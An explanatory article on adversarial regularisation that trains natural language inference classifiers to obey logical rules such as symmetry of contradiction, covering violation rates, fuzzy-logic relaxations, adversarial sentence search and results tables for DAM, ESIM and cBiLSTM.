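# Adversarial Regularisation for Rule Consistency in Language Models, and Why Trained Consistency Can Fail to Generalise

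## What does it mean for a language model to be consistent with a rule?

Adversarial regularisation trains a language model so that its answers to related questions fit together. A researcher writes down a logical rule that the answers should obey, a search procedure looks for inputs on which the model breaks the rule, and training penalises the model for those violations. *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge* (Minervini and Riedel, 2018) developed the method for neural networks that classify pairs of sentences. The same kind of inconsistency has since appeared in far larger models, including ones that judge whether a chatbot's reply breaks a written policy. Researchers still disagree about how much of the rule a model learns this way, and how much of the improvement is limited to inputs like those the search found.

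### Sentence pairs and the five rules

The task in 2018 was natural language inference (NLI). The model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and assigns one of three labels. Much of the training data came from the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. They gave crowd workers the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and asked them to write one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. Their instructions used the caption "Two dogs are running through a field" as the example premise.

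| Hypothesis | Label | Why |
|---|---|---|
| There are animals outdoors. | entailment | It must be true if the premise is. |
| Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | neutral | The premise leaves it open. |
| The pets are sitting on a couch. | contradiction | The dogs cannot run and sit at once. |

SNLI has about 570,000 such pairs. Ordinary training treats each pair separately, so it doesn't require the model's answer on one pair to be consistent with its answer on another. Minervini and Riedel wrote five rules relating these answers, each in the form "if the body holds, the head holds".

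| Rule | Body: the model answers that... | Head: it should also answer that... |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Entailment is reflexive | (no condition) | A entails A |
| 2. Contradiction is symmetric | A contradicts B | B contradicts A |
| 3. Entailment excludes reverse contradiction | A entails B | B does not contradict A |
| 4. Neutrality excludes reverse contradiction | A is neutral towards B | B does not contradict A |
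| 5. Entailment is transitive | A entails B, and B entails C | A entails C |

Large language models occasionally break even Rule 1, trivial as it looks. In *Math Natural Language Inference*, de Paiva, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked models whether mathematical sentences entail themselves, and the models answered incorrectly in 3 of 2,312 cases. One model answered "neutral" on the grounds that two identical sentences convey the same information, so there is no inference from one to the other.

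Such rules are useful because they expose errors without needing correct answers to compare against. Minervini and Riedel's example uses three sentences: "The girl plays", "The girl plays with a ball" and "The girl plays with a red ball". Suppose a model answers that the red-ball sentence entails the ball sentence, and that the ball sentence entails "The girl plays", but denies that the red-ball sentence entails "The girl plays". By rule 5, at least one of the three answers is wrong. Researchers can detect this without labelling or even reading the pairs, so they can search for errors in as much unlabelled text as their computers can process.

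The rule doesn't identify which of the three answers is wrong. Changing any one of them can remove the breach, so training can change an answer that was right.

### Consistent answers and correct answers

In *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019) call a prediction incorrect if it disagrees with what is known to be true, and a group of predictions inconsistent if they break a known rule. A model can therefore be accurate but inconsistent. The researchers tested a version of BERT, a language model from Google, that scored about 90% on the SNLI test set. In some unlabelled sentence triples, the model predicted that the first sentence entailed the second and that the second contradicted the third. It follows that the first contradicts the third, but the model failed to predict this in about 46% of those triples.

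Some, but not all, newer models show the same gap. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) used 350 families of questions, each made up of a base question and logically related rewrites of it. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, with extra reasoning switched off, answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly but was consistent across the whole family in only 60.3% of cases. OpenAI's o4-mini had nearly the same base accuracy, 98.6%, but was consistent across the whole family in 96.9% of cases.

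A model can also obey all five rules and still be inaccurate. A model that answers "entailment" to every pair does this. Every sentence entails itself, every chain of entailments closes, and the rules about contradiction are never broken because the model never predicts one. But SNLI has roughly equal numbers of the three labels, so the model is wrong about two thirds of the time. A model that always answers "neutral" breaks only rule 1. Li and colleagues, who trained on symmetry and transitivity, noted that without any labelled examples their consistency penalties could push every prediction towards "neutral".

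"Consistency" has no settled meaning in the wider literature. In their survey *Consistency in Language Models*, Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) found that researchers use the word for logical properties such as symmetry and transitivity, for giving the same answer to paraphrases, and for holding to the same moral values across situations. They also point out that a model can be internally consistent and factually wrong. Adversarial regularisation needs the narrow, logical sense because it converts each rule into an inconsistency loss, a number that grows with the degree of the breach and cannot be calculated from a vague ideal of coherence.

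### Two ways to count violations

How inconsistent is a given model? Li and colleagues define two rates. The global violation rate, $\rho$, divides the breaches by all the cases in the test. The conditional violation rate, $\tau$, divides them only by the cases in which the body of the rule holds:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{cases that break the rule}}{\text{all cases}} \qquad \tau = \frac{\text{cases that break the rule}}{\text{cases in which the body holds}}$$

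The table below uses ten invented sentence pairs and two invented models, X and Y. Each model judges every pair in both orders, answering E, N or C for entailment, neutral or contradiction. The rule is symmetry in the two-way form that Li and colleagues use, where a pair is a contradiction in one order if and only if it is a contradiction in the other. The rule's body therefore holds whenever a model answers C in at least one order, and the model breaks the rule if it answers C in only one.

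| Pair | X: original order | X: swapped | Y: original order | Y: swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | C | N |
| 2 | C | C | N | N |
| 3 | C | N | N | N |
| 4 | N | C | N | N |
| 5 | C | E | N | N |
| 6 | E | N | E | N |
| 7 | N | E | N | E |
| 8 | E | E | E | E |
| 9 | N | N | N | N |
| 10 | N | N | N | N |

Model X answers C in at least one order for five pairs and breaks the rule in three of them (3, 4 and 5). Its global rate is 3/10, or 30%, and its conditional rate is 3/5, or 60%. Model Y answers C only once, in pair 1, and gives a different answer when the sentences are swapped. Its global rate is 1/10, or 10%, and its conditional rate is 1/1, or 100%.

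So Y looks three times better than X by its global rate and much worse by its conditional rate. Its global rate is lower because it has nearly stopped answering C, the label the rule is about, and not because it is better at symmetry. A rule of the form "if P then Q" cannot be broken when P is false. A model that never answered C would have a global rate of zero and an undefined conditional rate, since it would be zero divided by zero.

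The two rates can also differ greatly without any gaming, because the rule's body rarely holds. In the test by Li and colleagues, an ordinary BERT broke the rule "if A entails B and B contradicts C, then A contradicts C" in 1.8% of all triples, but in 49.6% of the triples that met its two conditions, which made up fewer than 4% of the total.

Which rate is more useful depends on the purpose. Only the global rate measures how often breaches occur in a given body of text. The conditional rate can also be based on very few cases, as Y's is based on a single pair. Li and colleagues want both rates to be low, and they show that both generalise the ordinary error rate. If we write each labelled example as a rule whose body is always true ("in any case, answer C here"), both rates equal the error rate.

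### One scene or two?

The rule that contradiction is symmetric depends on an assumption about what the sentences describe, even though it looks like a law of logic. Bowman and colleagues pair "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" with "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean". The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same sinking, but if they describe two different sinkings, both can be true and the pair is neutral.

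The contradiction labels in a corpus depend on whether both sentences are assumed to describe the same event, and either choice causes problems. Without that assumption, only sweeping universal claims contradict anything. With it, the statement that Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court contradicts "I had a sandwich for lunch today", since one event cannot be both. SNLI reduces the problem by treating both sentences as descriptions of one photograph. Minervini and Riedel's test data follow the same convention. One of their pairs combines a caption about a man in a suit walking through a train station with one about two boys on a skateboard. The pair is labelled "contradiction" in both orders, which makes sense only if both captions have to describe the same picture.

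Leaving the matter open is worse, because annotators then settle it case by case. In *Correcting Contradictions*, Kalouli, Real and de Paiva examined SICK, another corpus derived from picture captions, in which each annotator had seen a pair in one order only. Of its 9,840 pairs, they found 611 that were labelled a contradiction in one order and something else, nearly always "neutral", in the other. Some were mistakes or garbled sentences, but much of the inconsistency came from sentences with "a" or "an" and no common referent. Whether "A fearful little boy is on a climbing wall" contradicts "A fearful little boy is on the ground" depends on whether there is one boy or two, and the annotators had no instructions on this. Human labels can therefore break rule 2 as well, and training on them teaches a model to break it.

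A model that firmly assumes two sentences describe the same event can make errors when they don't. In *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) collected 1,143 pairs, each made up of a claim and a Wikipedia sentence that a search engine had retrieved for it, often about something else. When a model they had trained on five NLI datasets answered "contradiction", it was right only about 16% of the time. They had chosen pairs that another NLI model had labelled "entailment" or "contradiction", so the figure overstates how often this error occurs in ordinary use. Still, one would expect this kind of error from a model trained only on pairs that describe the same event.

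The rules also assume that every sentence describes a situation that could occur. *Reverse-engineering NLI* (Blanck, Noble and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) compares several logical definitions of the three labels and checks which rules follow from each. On one definition, A entails B if B is true in every possible situation in which A is true. Another also requires A to describe something possible. It finds that all five rules hold under both definitions when the assumption is met, and that some fail otherwise. For example, under the second definition, "A dog is asleep" contradicts "A square has three sides", but the swapped pair is neutral because its premise is impossible. Captions of real photographs easily meet the assumption, but when a sentence describes something impossible, breaking a rule may not be an error.

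### Rules about answers, rules in the input, rules for conduct

The five rules describe how a model's answers should relate to one another, but the model never reads them. They appear in the researcher's notes and in the training penalty. Other research includes rules in the model's input as sentences. In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) gave a model short descriptions of invented worlds. For example, if Bob is big, big people are rough, and all rough people are green, the model should chain the two rules and answer "true" when asked whether Bob is green. The facts and rules change from question to question, so memorising them doesn't help. A conventional logic program can work out every answer, which gives this task an answer key.

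Companies now also write rules of conduct in ordinary prose and use one model to judge whether another follows them. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, tested such judges on a simplified set of 57 rules from OpenAI's published model specification. In one scenario, a user asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old, and the assistant replies that it is generally considered safe and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this reply broke the rule against giving regulated advice when shown only that rule, but found no violation when shown the whole ruleset.

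This is again a breach that needs no answer key. Liao and colleagues score each verdict as 1 for a violation, ½ for unsure and 0 for none, and require the verdict on a ruleset $C$ to equal the highest verdict on any rule $c_i$ in it:

$$Y_C = \max_i Y_{c_i}$$

In the melatonin case the right-hand side is 1 and the left-hand side is 0. The logic is as simple as that of rule 2, but a violation is less clearly a mistake here than it is with a swapped pair of captions. Lawyers routinely read one clause in the light of its neighbours, so a judge model that softens a rule when it sees the others might in principle be interpreting it properly.

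### What counts as new

A model's training distribution is the kinds of input it was trained on and their proportions. A probe is an input or set of inputs designed to test one ability or rule. How informative a good score on a probe is depends on how far the probe is from the training distribution, and a probe can differ from that distribution in several ways.

Suppose training has penalised a model for breaking rule 2 on captions about dogs. Testing it on captions about boats changes only the sentences. Asking "Could both of these be true at once?" changes the wording, checking whether entailment is transitive changes the rule, and asking for a verdict on a chatbot's reply changes the task. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) divides generalisation more finely, into six types. These include generalisation to other domains, tasks and languages, and compositional generalisation,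 in which familiar parts appear in unfamiliar combinations. A model that has learned to chain two written rules needs something like compositional generalisation to chain five.

Probes often differ from the training data in more than one way. For a model trained only on SNLI, the Wikipedia test of Chen and colleagues replaces captions with encyclopaedia prose, and the paired sentences no longer describe the same scene. Either change could explain the model's poor result. But a model they trained on VitaminC, a dataset of claims and Wikipedia evidence, also did badly, and about four in five of the contradictions it predicted were false. This suggests that unfamiliar prose was not the main problem.

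## How does adversarial regularisation turn a rule into a training signal?

A neural network learns through many small changes to its parameters, each chosen to lower a number called the loss. A model either breaks a rule on a pair of sentences or it doesn't, so a small change to the parameters nearly always leaves the count of broken rules unchanged. The count therefore doesn't work as a loss, because it doesn't show which changes would lower it. Minervini and Riedel instead measure how badly a model breaks a rule, using the probabilities it computes for the three labels before it picks one.

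### The inconsistency loss

If the head of a rule must hold whenever the body holds, then the head should be at least as probable as the body. The inconsistency loss is the amount by which the model's probabilities fall short of this:

$$J_I = \max\big(0,\; p(\text{body}) - p(\text{head})\big)$$

Under rule 2, the symmetry of contradiction, a model that gives a probability of 0.9 to "A contradicts B" and 0.2 to "B contradicts A" has a loss of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The loss would be zero if both probabilities were 0.9 or both were 0.2.

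The body of Rule 5, the transitivity of entailment, has two parts, "A entails B" and "B entails C", so the loss requires a way to combine their probabilities into one number. The usual tool is a t-norm, a function that extends the logical "and" from true and false to all numbers between 0 and 1. The order and grouping of the inputs don't affect a t-norm's result, raising an input never lowers it, and combining $a$ with 1 returns $a$. Minervini and Riedel use the simplest t-norm, the Gödel t-norm, which takes the minimum. If the two entailments have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the body's value is 0.8. If the model gives "A entails C" a probability of only 0.3, the loss is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

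The other rules fit the same formula. Rule 1 has no condition, so its body has probability 1 and the loss is one minus the probability of "A entails A". Rules 3 and 4 have a negated head, "B does not contradict A", whose probability is one minus that of "B contradicts A".

The loss doesn't exactly track the number of violations. If the model gives contradiction a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.6 in the other, it answers "contradiction" both times and obeys rule 2, but the loss is 0.3. A violation can also produce no loss. Suppose the model gives contradiction 0.40 and the other two labels 0.30 each in one order, so it answers "contradiction". In the swapped order, it gives contradiction 0.42 and entailment 0.50, so it answers "entailment". This breaks rule 2, but the loss for the breach is zero because 0.42 exceeds 0.40. Such cases should be uncommon in confident classifiers because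 the model has to be unsure in both orders.

### Searching for sentences that break a rule

This loss requires no labels, so one can compute it on any sentences. Minervini and Riedel look for the sentences on which it is largest and use them as adversarial examples. Each example consists of one, two or three sentences, depending on the rule.

Maximising the loss alone could produce gibberish on which the classifier's answers are erratic. So they add a cap on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model: the lower the probability of each successive word, the higher the perplexity. (The published formula puts the upper limit on the log-probability instead, which would exclude the most natural sentences, but the surrounding text describes a cap on perplexity.)

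The search starts from sentences in the training corpus, or from sentences that the language model generated. It then makes small edits of three kinds:

- change one word;
- delete a subtree of the sentence's parse, meaning a complete grammatical unit such as "in the water";
- insert a subtree from another sentence in the corpus.

The search discards every edited version above the perplexity cap and keeps the one with the highest inconsistency loss.

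One of the resulting pairs began as "A man in uniform is pushing a medical bed" and "a man is pushing something". Changing "pushing" to "carrying" in the second sentence raised the loss from 0.01 to 0.92. The filter was loose enough to allow worse edits. "A school is hosting an event" became "A dog is hosting an event", which is grammatical but implausible, and "A person that is hungry" became "A person that is holding", which isn't a sentence. The language model measures only how likely a sequence of words is. It doesn't check that the sentences describe a possible scene, which the rules assume, or that they describe the same scene.

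One of the transitivity examples used these three sentences:

1. A boy is drinking out of a water fountain shaped like a woman.
2. A male is getting a drink of water.
3. A man is getting a drink of water.

The classifier gave 0.96 to the first sentence entailing the second and 0.93 to the second entailing the third, but almost zero to the first entailing the third. These scores severely violate rule 5. Minervini and Riedel point out that the mistake is the 0.93, because a male may be a boy. The near-zero score was correct, since the first sentence is about a boy and the third is about a man. The loss would be just as high if the near-zero score had been the mistake.

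### Training against the search

Training combines the ordinary loss on labelled data, $J_D$, with the inconsistency loss on the worst sentences the search can find:

$$\min_{\Theta}\; \Big[\, J_D(\Theta) + \lambda \max_{S}\, J_I(S;\Theta) \,\Big] \qquad \text{with the perplexity of } S \text{ below the cap}$$

Here $\Theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $S$ for a set of sentences, and $\lambda$ for the weight given to consistency relative to accuracy on the labels. Minervini and Riedel tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.0001 to 0.1. The inner part of the formula maximises the loss over choices of sentences, and the outer part minimises it over the parameters.

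Nobody can solve both parts at once for a neural network, so the algorithm alternates between them:

```
start from a trained model
for each batch of labelled pairs:
    repeat n times:
        sample a set of sentences
        make many slightly edited copies of the set
        drop every copy whose perplexity is above the cap
        keep the copy with the highest inconsistency loss
    total = data loss on the batch + λ × (sum of the n inconsistency losses)
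    change the parameters slightly, in the direction that lowers the total
```

Minervini and Riedel ran this training for ten passes over the data, starting from classifiers they had already trained in the usual way. The loss on the labelled data has to stay in the total, because a model could otherwise reach zero inconsistency by giving every pair the same answer.

The algorithm has to keep generating new examples because the model stops learning from the old ones. Once the model has learned to treat "carrying" and "pushing" consistently, that pair produces no loss, but the same parameter changes may have caused the model to break the rule on other examples. A fixed set of hard cases would not adapt to these changes.

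The search only approximates the $\max$ in the formula. It makes one round of edits to a sample of sentences and keeps the largest breach it finds, which is a lower bound on the worst breach. A low score can therefore mean either that the model has become consistent or that the search was too weak to find a larger breach.

### Where the method came from

The method grew out of earlier work in which researchers could sometimes calculate the worst case exactly. In *Adversarial Sets for Regularising Neural Link Predictors*, Minervini, Demeester and colleagues (2017) worked with knowledge graphs, which store facts as triples such as (is-a, cat, feline). A link predictor estimates which missing triples are true. It may give high scores to "a cat is a feline" and "a feline is an animal" but a low score to "a cat is an animal", which is the same failure of transitivity as with sentences.

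Link predictors are much simpler than sentence classifiers. In one of them, DistMult, each entity is a list of numbers $h$, each relation is a list of numbers $\theta$, and the score of a triple is the sum of their products, position by position:

$$\text{score}_r(h_1, h_2) = \sum_i \theta_{r,i}\, h_{1,i}\, h_{2,i}$$

One of the rules in their tests was that if a country has a certain city as its capital, then the country contains that city. Call the first relation $b$, for body, and the second $r$. The degree to which a pair of entities breaks the rule is the first score minus the second:

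$$\sum_i (\theta_{b,i} - \theta_{r,i})\, h_{1,i}\, h_{2,i}$$

The adversary doesn't have to choose real countries and cities. It may choose any two lists of numbers, provided that each number lies between 0 and 1. The worst choice is then easy to find. It has 1 wherever $\theta_{b,i}$ is larger than $\theta_{r,i}$ and 0 everywhere else, and the worst possible breach is

$$\sum_i \max(0,\; \theta_{b,i} - \theta_{r,i})$$

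With invented values of (0.5, 0.2, 0.9) for "capital" and (0.3, 0.6, 0.9) for "contains", the differences are 0.2, −0.4 and 0, so the worst breach is 0.2. Raising the first number of "contains" from 0.3 to 0.5 removes this breach. The rule then holds for every pair of entities the model could represent, including pairs that never appeared in training.

Minervini and colleagues derived such closed-form solutions for three simple kinds of rule in two link predictors. Training with them took about a fifth as long as training with a search. For transitivity, they used gradient ascent, which repeatedly nudges the entities' numbers in the direction that increases the violation of the rule.

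Their derivations also show that a technical choice can turn a one-way rule into a two-way rule. Some link predictors require the squares of an entity's numbers to add up to 1, which allows negative numbers. The worst breach is then the largest difference between $\theta_b$ and $\theta_r$ in either direction. It is zero only if the two lists are identical, so satisfying the rule perfectly would make "has as its capital" and "contains" the same relation.

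On a subset of the Freebase knowledge graph, the method raised the mean reciprocal rank of a link predictor called ComplEx from 0.641 to 0.698. This measure is the average of 1 divided by the correct answer's position in the model's ranking, so a perfect score is 1. Nearly all of the gain came from test facts that follow logically from the rules, where the score rose from 0.887 to 0.984. On the other test facts, it rose from 0.329 to 0.338. The method did not significantly improve the score on WordNet, a database of word meanings, possibly because the model could already learn the rules from the training data.

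The same shortcut doesn't work for sentences. There is nothing halfway between "pushing" and "carrying", so the search has to try separate edits. The network that turns the words into the three probabilities is also far too complicated for a formula like the one above. One could search over the numbers that represent words inside the network, much as the 2017 adversary did with entities, but most of the resulting points wouldn't correspond to any word, and it would be unclear whether the rules should apply to them.

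Minervini and colleagues saw the freedom from real entities as an advantage, because it forced the model to learn general relations between "capital" and "contains" instead of facts about particular places. However, when the adversary has to produce actual sentences, training penalises inconsistency only on those sentences. Whether the improvement extends to other sentences is no longer mathematically guaranteed and depends on how the network generalises.

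### Consistency losses without a search

Li and colleagues did not use an adversary. They applied their losses to labelled pairs with the two sentences swapped, and to pairs and triples of captions sampled at random within a topic. They also used a different t-norm, the product, in which "A and B" has the value $ab$. Under this t-norm, "if A then B" has the value $\min(1, b/a)$, which is 1 whenever the head is at least as probable as the body.

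One attraction of the product is that the standard loss for training classifiers turns out to be a consistency loss as well. A labelled example counts as a rule whose body is always true, so the body has the value 1 and the value of the whole rule is $\min(1, p/1) = p$, the probability that the model gives to the correct label. A dataset is the claim that all of these rules hold together. With the product as "and", its value is the product of all those probabilities. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

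$$-\log \prod_{j} p_j = \sum_{j} -\log p_j$$

This is cross-entropy, the loss that Minervini and Riedel also use for their labelled data, so labels and logical rules become training signals in the same way.

Applied to symmetry, the recipe gives a different number from the one above. The two-way form of symmetry that Li and colleagues use makes two rules. If the two probabilities are $p$ and $p'$, the product of the two rules is the smaller divided by the larger, and its negative logarithm is

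$$|\log p - \log p'|$$

For 0.9 and 0.2, the logarithmic loss of Li and colleagues is about 1.50, while the inconsistency loss of Minervini and Riedel is 0.7. The size matters little, since a weight like $\lambda$ can rescale it. The more important difference is that the logarithmic loss depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, while the inconsistency loss depends on the difference between them. If the model gives contradiction a probability of 0.09 in one order and 0.02 in the other, it is fairly sure both times that there is no contradiction. The inconsistency loss falls to 0.07, but the logarithmic loss is still 1.50, so it penalises this disagreement as heavily as a change from 0.9 to 0.2.

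This has an advantage. Because two probabilities are hardly ever exactly equal, almost every pair produces some loss, and random sentences are enough to train on. In the first pass over the data, more than 97% of the pairs produced a positive symmetry loss. Transitivity was different. The part of its loss that corresponds to rule 5 is

$$\max\big(0,\; \log p(A \text{ entails } B) + \log p(B \text{ entails } C) - \log p(A \text{ entails } C)\big)$$

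which is about 0.88 for the earlier probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. Only 12% of the random triples produced any transitivity loss when Li and colleagues used 5% of the labelled data, and only 6.8% when they used all of it. Random captions seldom entail one another, so the body of the rule is seldom probable. The case for an adversary is therefore strongest for rules with several conditions, where chance rarely supplies a useful example.

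### The choice of "and" and "if"

Researchers call this conversion of logic into arithmetic a relaxation. There are many relaxations. They all agree when every input is 0 or 1, but differ when inputs fall in between. The table applies four of them to the transitivity example, where the two entailments in the body have values of 0.9 and 0.8 and the head has a value of 0.3. The last column gives the truth value of the whole rule, where 1 means fully satisfied.

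| Relaxation | "x and y" | Body | "if x then y" | Whole rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-Gödel | min(x, y) | 0.80 | max(1 − x, y) | 0.30 |
| S-Product | xy | 0.72 | 1 − x + xy | 0.50 |
| R-Product | xy | 0.72 | min(1, y/x) | 0.42 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, x + y − 1) | 0.70 | min(1, 1 − x + y) | 0.60 |

The letter S marks relaxations that treat "if x then y" as "not x, or y". The letter R marks those that derive the "if" from the t-norm, so that it equals 1 whenever y is at least as large as x. Li and colleagues use R-Product. Minervini and Riedel use a hybrid that takes its "and" from Gödel, but whose penalty, max(0, body − head), is one minus the Łukasiewicz "if".

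Medina Grespan, Gupta and Srikumar (2021), in *Evaluating Relaxations of Logic for Neural Networks*, tested how well relaxations preserve statements that are true by logic alone. The simplest is "A implies A". Under S-Product, its value when A has probability $a$ is $1 - a + a^2$. That is 1 at both ends but only 0.75 when $a$ is 0.5, and the average over all values of $a$ is

$$\int_0^1 (1 - a + a^2)\, da = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{5}{6}$$

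Under R-Product and Łukasiewicz the value is always 1.

The missing sixth affects training. Suppose a model gives contradiction a probability of 0.5 in both orders. The model is perfectly symmetric, but S-Product values rule 2 at 0.75 and so produces a penalty. The model can reduce this penalty by moving both probabilities towards 0 or both towards 1. This would teach it to give more extreme probabilities, which has nothing to do with symmetry. Minervini and Riedel's loss is correctly zero in this case.

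Łukasiewicz preserved these logical truths best overall, but it did badly in training. Medina Grespan and colleagues trained one classifier on labelled images of handwritten digits, and two more to give the last digit of the sum or the product of two such digits. The sum and product classifiers received no labels and could learn only from the rule that their answers must agree with the digit classifier's. With 1,000 labelled digits, their average accuracy was 88.0% under R-Product, 87.3% under S-Gödel, 76.9% under S-Product and 75.9% under Łukasiewicz.

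The Łukasiewicz "and" of $n$ statements is zero unless their average probability exceeds $(n-1)/n$. For 1,000 labelled images that threshold is 99.9%, which no untrained model comes near, so the loss is flat and training can't begin. Even the 75.9% came from a softened version. S-Gödel was also unstable, and reached its score only because the researchers had started the training with R-Product.

They recommend R-Product, but the earlier *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) found nearly the opposite. Its experiment also used handwritten digits, with labels for 1% of the images and rules about when two images show the same digit. Without any rules, the model recognised 95.0% of the digits. The Łukasiewicz "if" raised this to 97.0% and the S-Product "if" to 96.9%, while the R-Product "if" lowered it to 94.0%.

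The two experiments disagree partly because Medina Grespan and colleagues put the labelled data through the relaxation as well, which meant joining thousands of statements with "and", while Van Krieken and colleagues added their rules to an ordinary cross-entropy loss. Minervini and Riedel also add their rules to a cross-entropy loss, and those rules never join more than two statements, so the flat region that made Łukasiewicz fail shouldn't affect them. The poor result for R-Product is harder to explain, because the two experiments also differed in their rules and in how they combined the conditions of a rule. Neither experiment involved sentences, so they don't establish which relaxation is best for natural language inference, but they do show that the choice can determine whether a rule helps or harms.

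### When the search finds nothing

The minimum also has a drawback, because it depends on only one input at a time and the other receives no training signal (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026, *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*). With entailments at 0.9 and 0.8, training adjusts the 0.8 and the head but leaves the 0.9 alone. In the example of the boy at the water fountain, the lower figure happened to belong to the wrong answer, but the method doesn't ensure this. The product sends a signal to both inputs, but "A and A" no longer equals A, since 0.9 × 0.9 is 0.81. By a theorem that Flinkow and colleagues cite, no "and" on the real numbers can leave "A and A" equal to A, give the same result however its inputs are grouped, and always respond to both inputs. Their own logic uses a smooth approximation of the minimum and gives up the first property.

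They tested it on small image classifiers, with an objective of the same form as Minervini and Riedel's: the ordinary loss plus a weight times the worst breach of a rule near each training image. With images, they could check the outcome using both an attack, which searches for a breach as in training, and a verifier, which can prove that no change to the pixels up to a set size breaks the rule.

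The attack and the verifier gave very different results. One rule required the correct digit to keep the highest score under small changes to the image. For models trained with the Gödel relaxation, the attack found no breach for 94.7% of the test images. Flinkow and colleagues ran the verifier on a random subset, where it confirmed the rule for 0.0% of the images and ran out of time on only 0.4%. So almost every image had a breach nearby, which the attack had usually missed. Product and Łukasiewicz did no better. With the new logic, the attack found no breach for 67.7% of the images and the verifier confirmed the rule for 46.0%, though the verifier's figure varied widely between training runs. Flinkow and colleagues describe the experiments as purely demonstrative.

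They suspect that flat losses are part of the cause. Under the older relaxations, the loss stays at zero once a model satisfies the rule, so it doesn't indicate where an attack might find a nearby violation. The inconsistency loss for sentences has the same flat region. A pair that barely obeys rule 2 and a pair that obeys it comfortably both score zero, so the loss can't guide the search towards the more promising pair to edit. Sentences also lack the second check that the verifier provides for images. Small changes to an image fill a box of pixel values, which the verifier can cover by calculation. Edits to a sentence form no such box, so researchers who train sentence classifiers this way have to rely on searches and samples.

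## How much did it improve models on the tests built for it?

Minervini and Riedel tried the method on DAM, cBiLSTM and ESIM, three classifiers that other researchers had published in 2016 and 2017. DAM compares every word of one sentence with every word of the other and combines the results. cBiLSTM and ESIM use LSTMs, networks that read a sentence word by word. On the SNLI test set, ESIM was 87.3% accurate, DAM 86.3% and cBiLSTM 81.0%.

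### Violations before the new training

They first counted how often each classifier broke rules 1 to 4 on the roughly 549,000 SNLI pairs it was trained on. The table gives conditional violation rates.

| Rule | cBiLSTM | DAM | ESIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Entailment is reflexive | 23.8% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 2. Contradiction is symmetric | 46.2% | 16.7% | 9.8% |
| 3. Entailment excludes reverse contradiction | 12.3% | 5.9% | 3.2% |
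| 4. Neutrality excludes reverse contradiction | 18.9% | 16.3% | 10.1% |

Some of these breaches were as severe as possible. For the sentences "Man sitting at a computer" and "The man is not outside running", DAM predicted "entailment" in one order and "contradiction" in the other, both with probabilities that round to 1.

Together, rules 2, 3 and 4 require contradiction to be symmetric. If a pair is a contradiction in one order, it must also be one in the other, so it can't be entailed or neutral there. Minervini and Riedel counted each pair once, starting from its original order. Rule 2 therefore catches pairs that a model calls contradictory only in the original order, and rules 3 and 4 catch pairs that it calls contradictory only when swapped. Combining the counts gives higher inconsistency rates than the 9.8% to 46.2% for rule 2 alone. Of the pairs that each model called a contradiction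 in at least one order, cBiLSTM did so in only one order for 60%, DAM for 33% and ESIM for 20%.

Large language models are still inconsistent about contradiction. When de Paiva and colleagues tested them on pairs of mathematical sentences in 2025, the models' verdict changed with the order of the sentences for about one pair in ten.

### Accuracy on the ordinary tests

Minervini and Riedel then fine-tuned each classifier with the inconsistency loss added. Violations on the SNLI test set fell drastically. Accuracy hardly changed on SNLI or on MultiNLI, a similar corpus with more varied text.

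| Classifier | SNLI, before → after | MultiNLI, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| cBiLSTM | 80.99% → 81.12% | 63.95% → 66.68% |
| DAM | 86.29% → 86.43% | 73.28% → 73.51% |
| ESIM | 87.25% → 87.55% | 75.22% → 75.80% |

The SNLI test set has about 10,000 pairs, so DAM's gain comes to roughly 14 more correct answers. Only cBiLSTM's 2.7-point gain on MultiNLI looks substantial. Minervini and Riedel suggest that classifiers score highly on these corpora by picking up accidental patterns in how crowd workers write, in which case making them more logically consistent would add little accuracy. A simpler reason for the small gains is that the SNLI test set presents each pair in only one order, so a classifier gets no credit for answering the swapped pair correctly.

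### Nine sets of worst cases

To measure what the ordinary tests miss, they built new test sets out of the SNLI test pairs:

1. Take one of the three classifiers, before the new training, and compute its inconsistency loss under rules 1 to 4 on every test pair, in both orders.
2. Keep the 100, 500 or 1,000 pairs with the highest total.
3. Add the swapped version of each pair. SNLI has no labels for these, so Minervini and Riedel labelled them by hand.

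Three classifiers and three sizes make nine sets. Each set is selected using only one classifier's probabilities, not the correct labels. The next table shows each classifier's accuracy on the smallest and largest sets, before and after adversarial regularisation. Bold marks the sets selected with that same classifier.

| Classifier and set size | Pairs selected with DAM | Pairs selected with ESIM | Pairs selected with cBiLSTM |
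|---|---|---|---|
| DAM, 100 | **47.4 → 83.3** | 55.7 → 71.4 | 81.5 → 93.0 |
| ESIM, 100 | 72.4 → 89.1 | **52.1 → 78.1** | 87.0 → 96.5 |
| cBiLSTM, 100 | 56.3 → 85.4 | 47.9 → 74.0 | **51.5 → 92.5** |
| DAM, 1,000 | **51.7 → 79.4** | 60.9 → 70.1 | 75.3 → 86.0 |
| ESIM, 1,000 | 76.9 → 85.1 | **60.8 → 73.3** | 82.1 → 88.5 |
| cBiLSTM, 1,000 | 61.8 → 78.7 | 53.7 → 65.4 | **53.2 → 83.6** |

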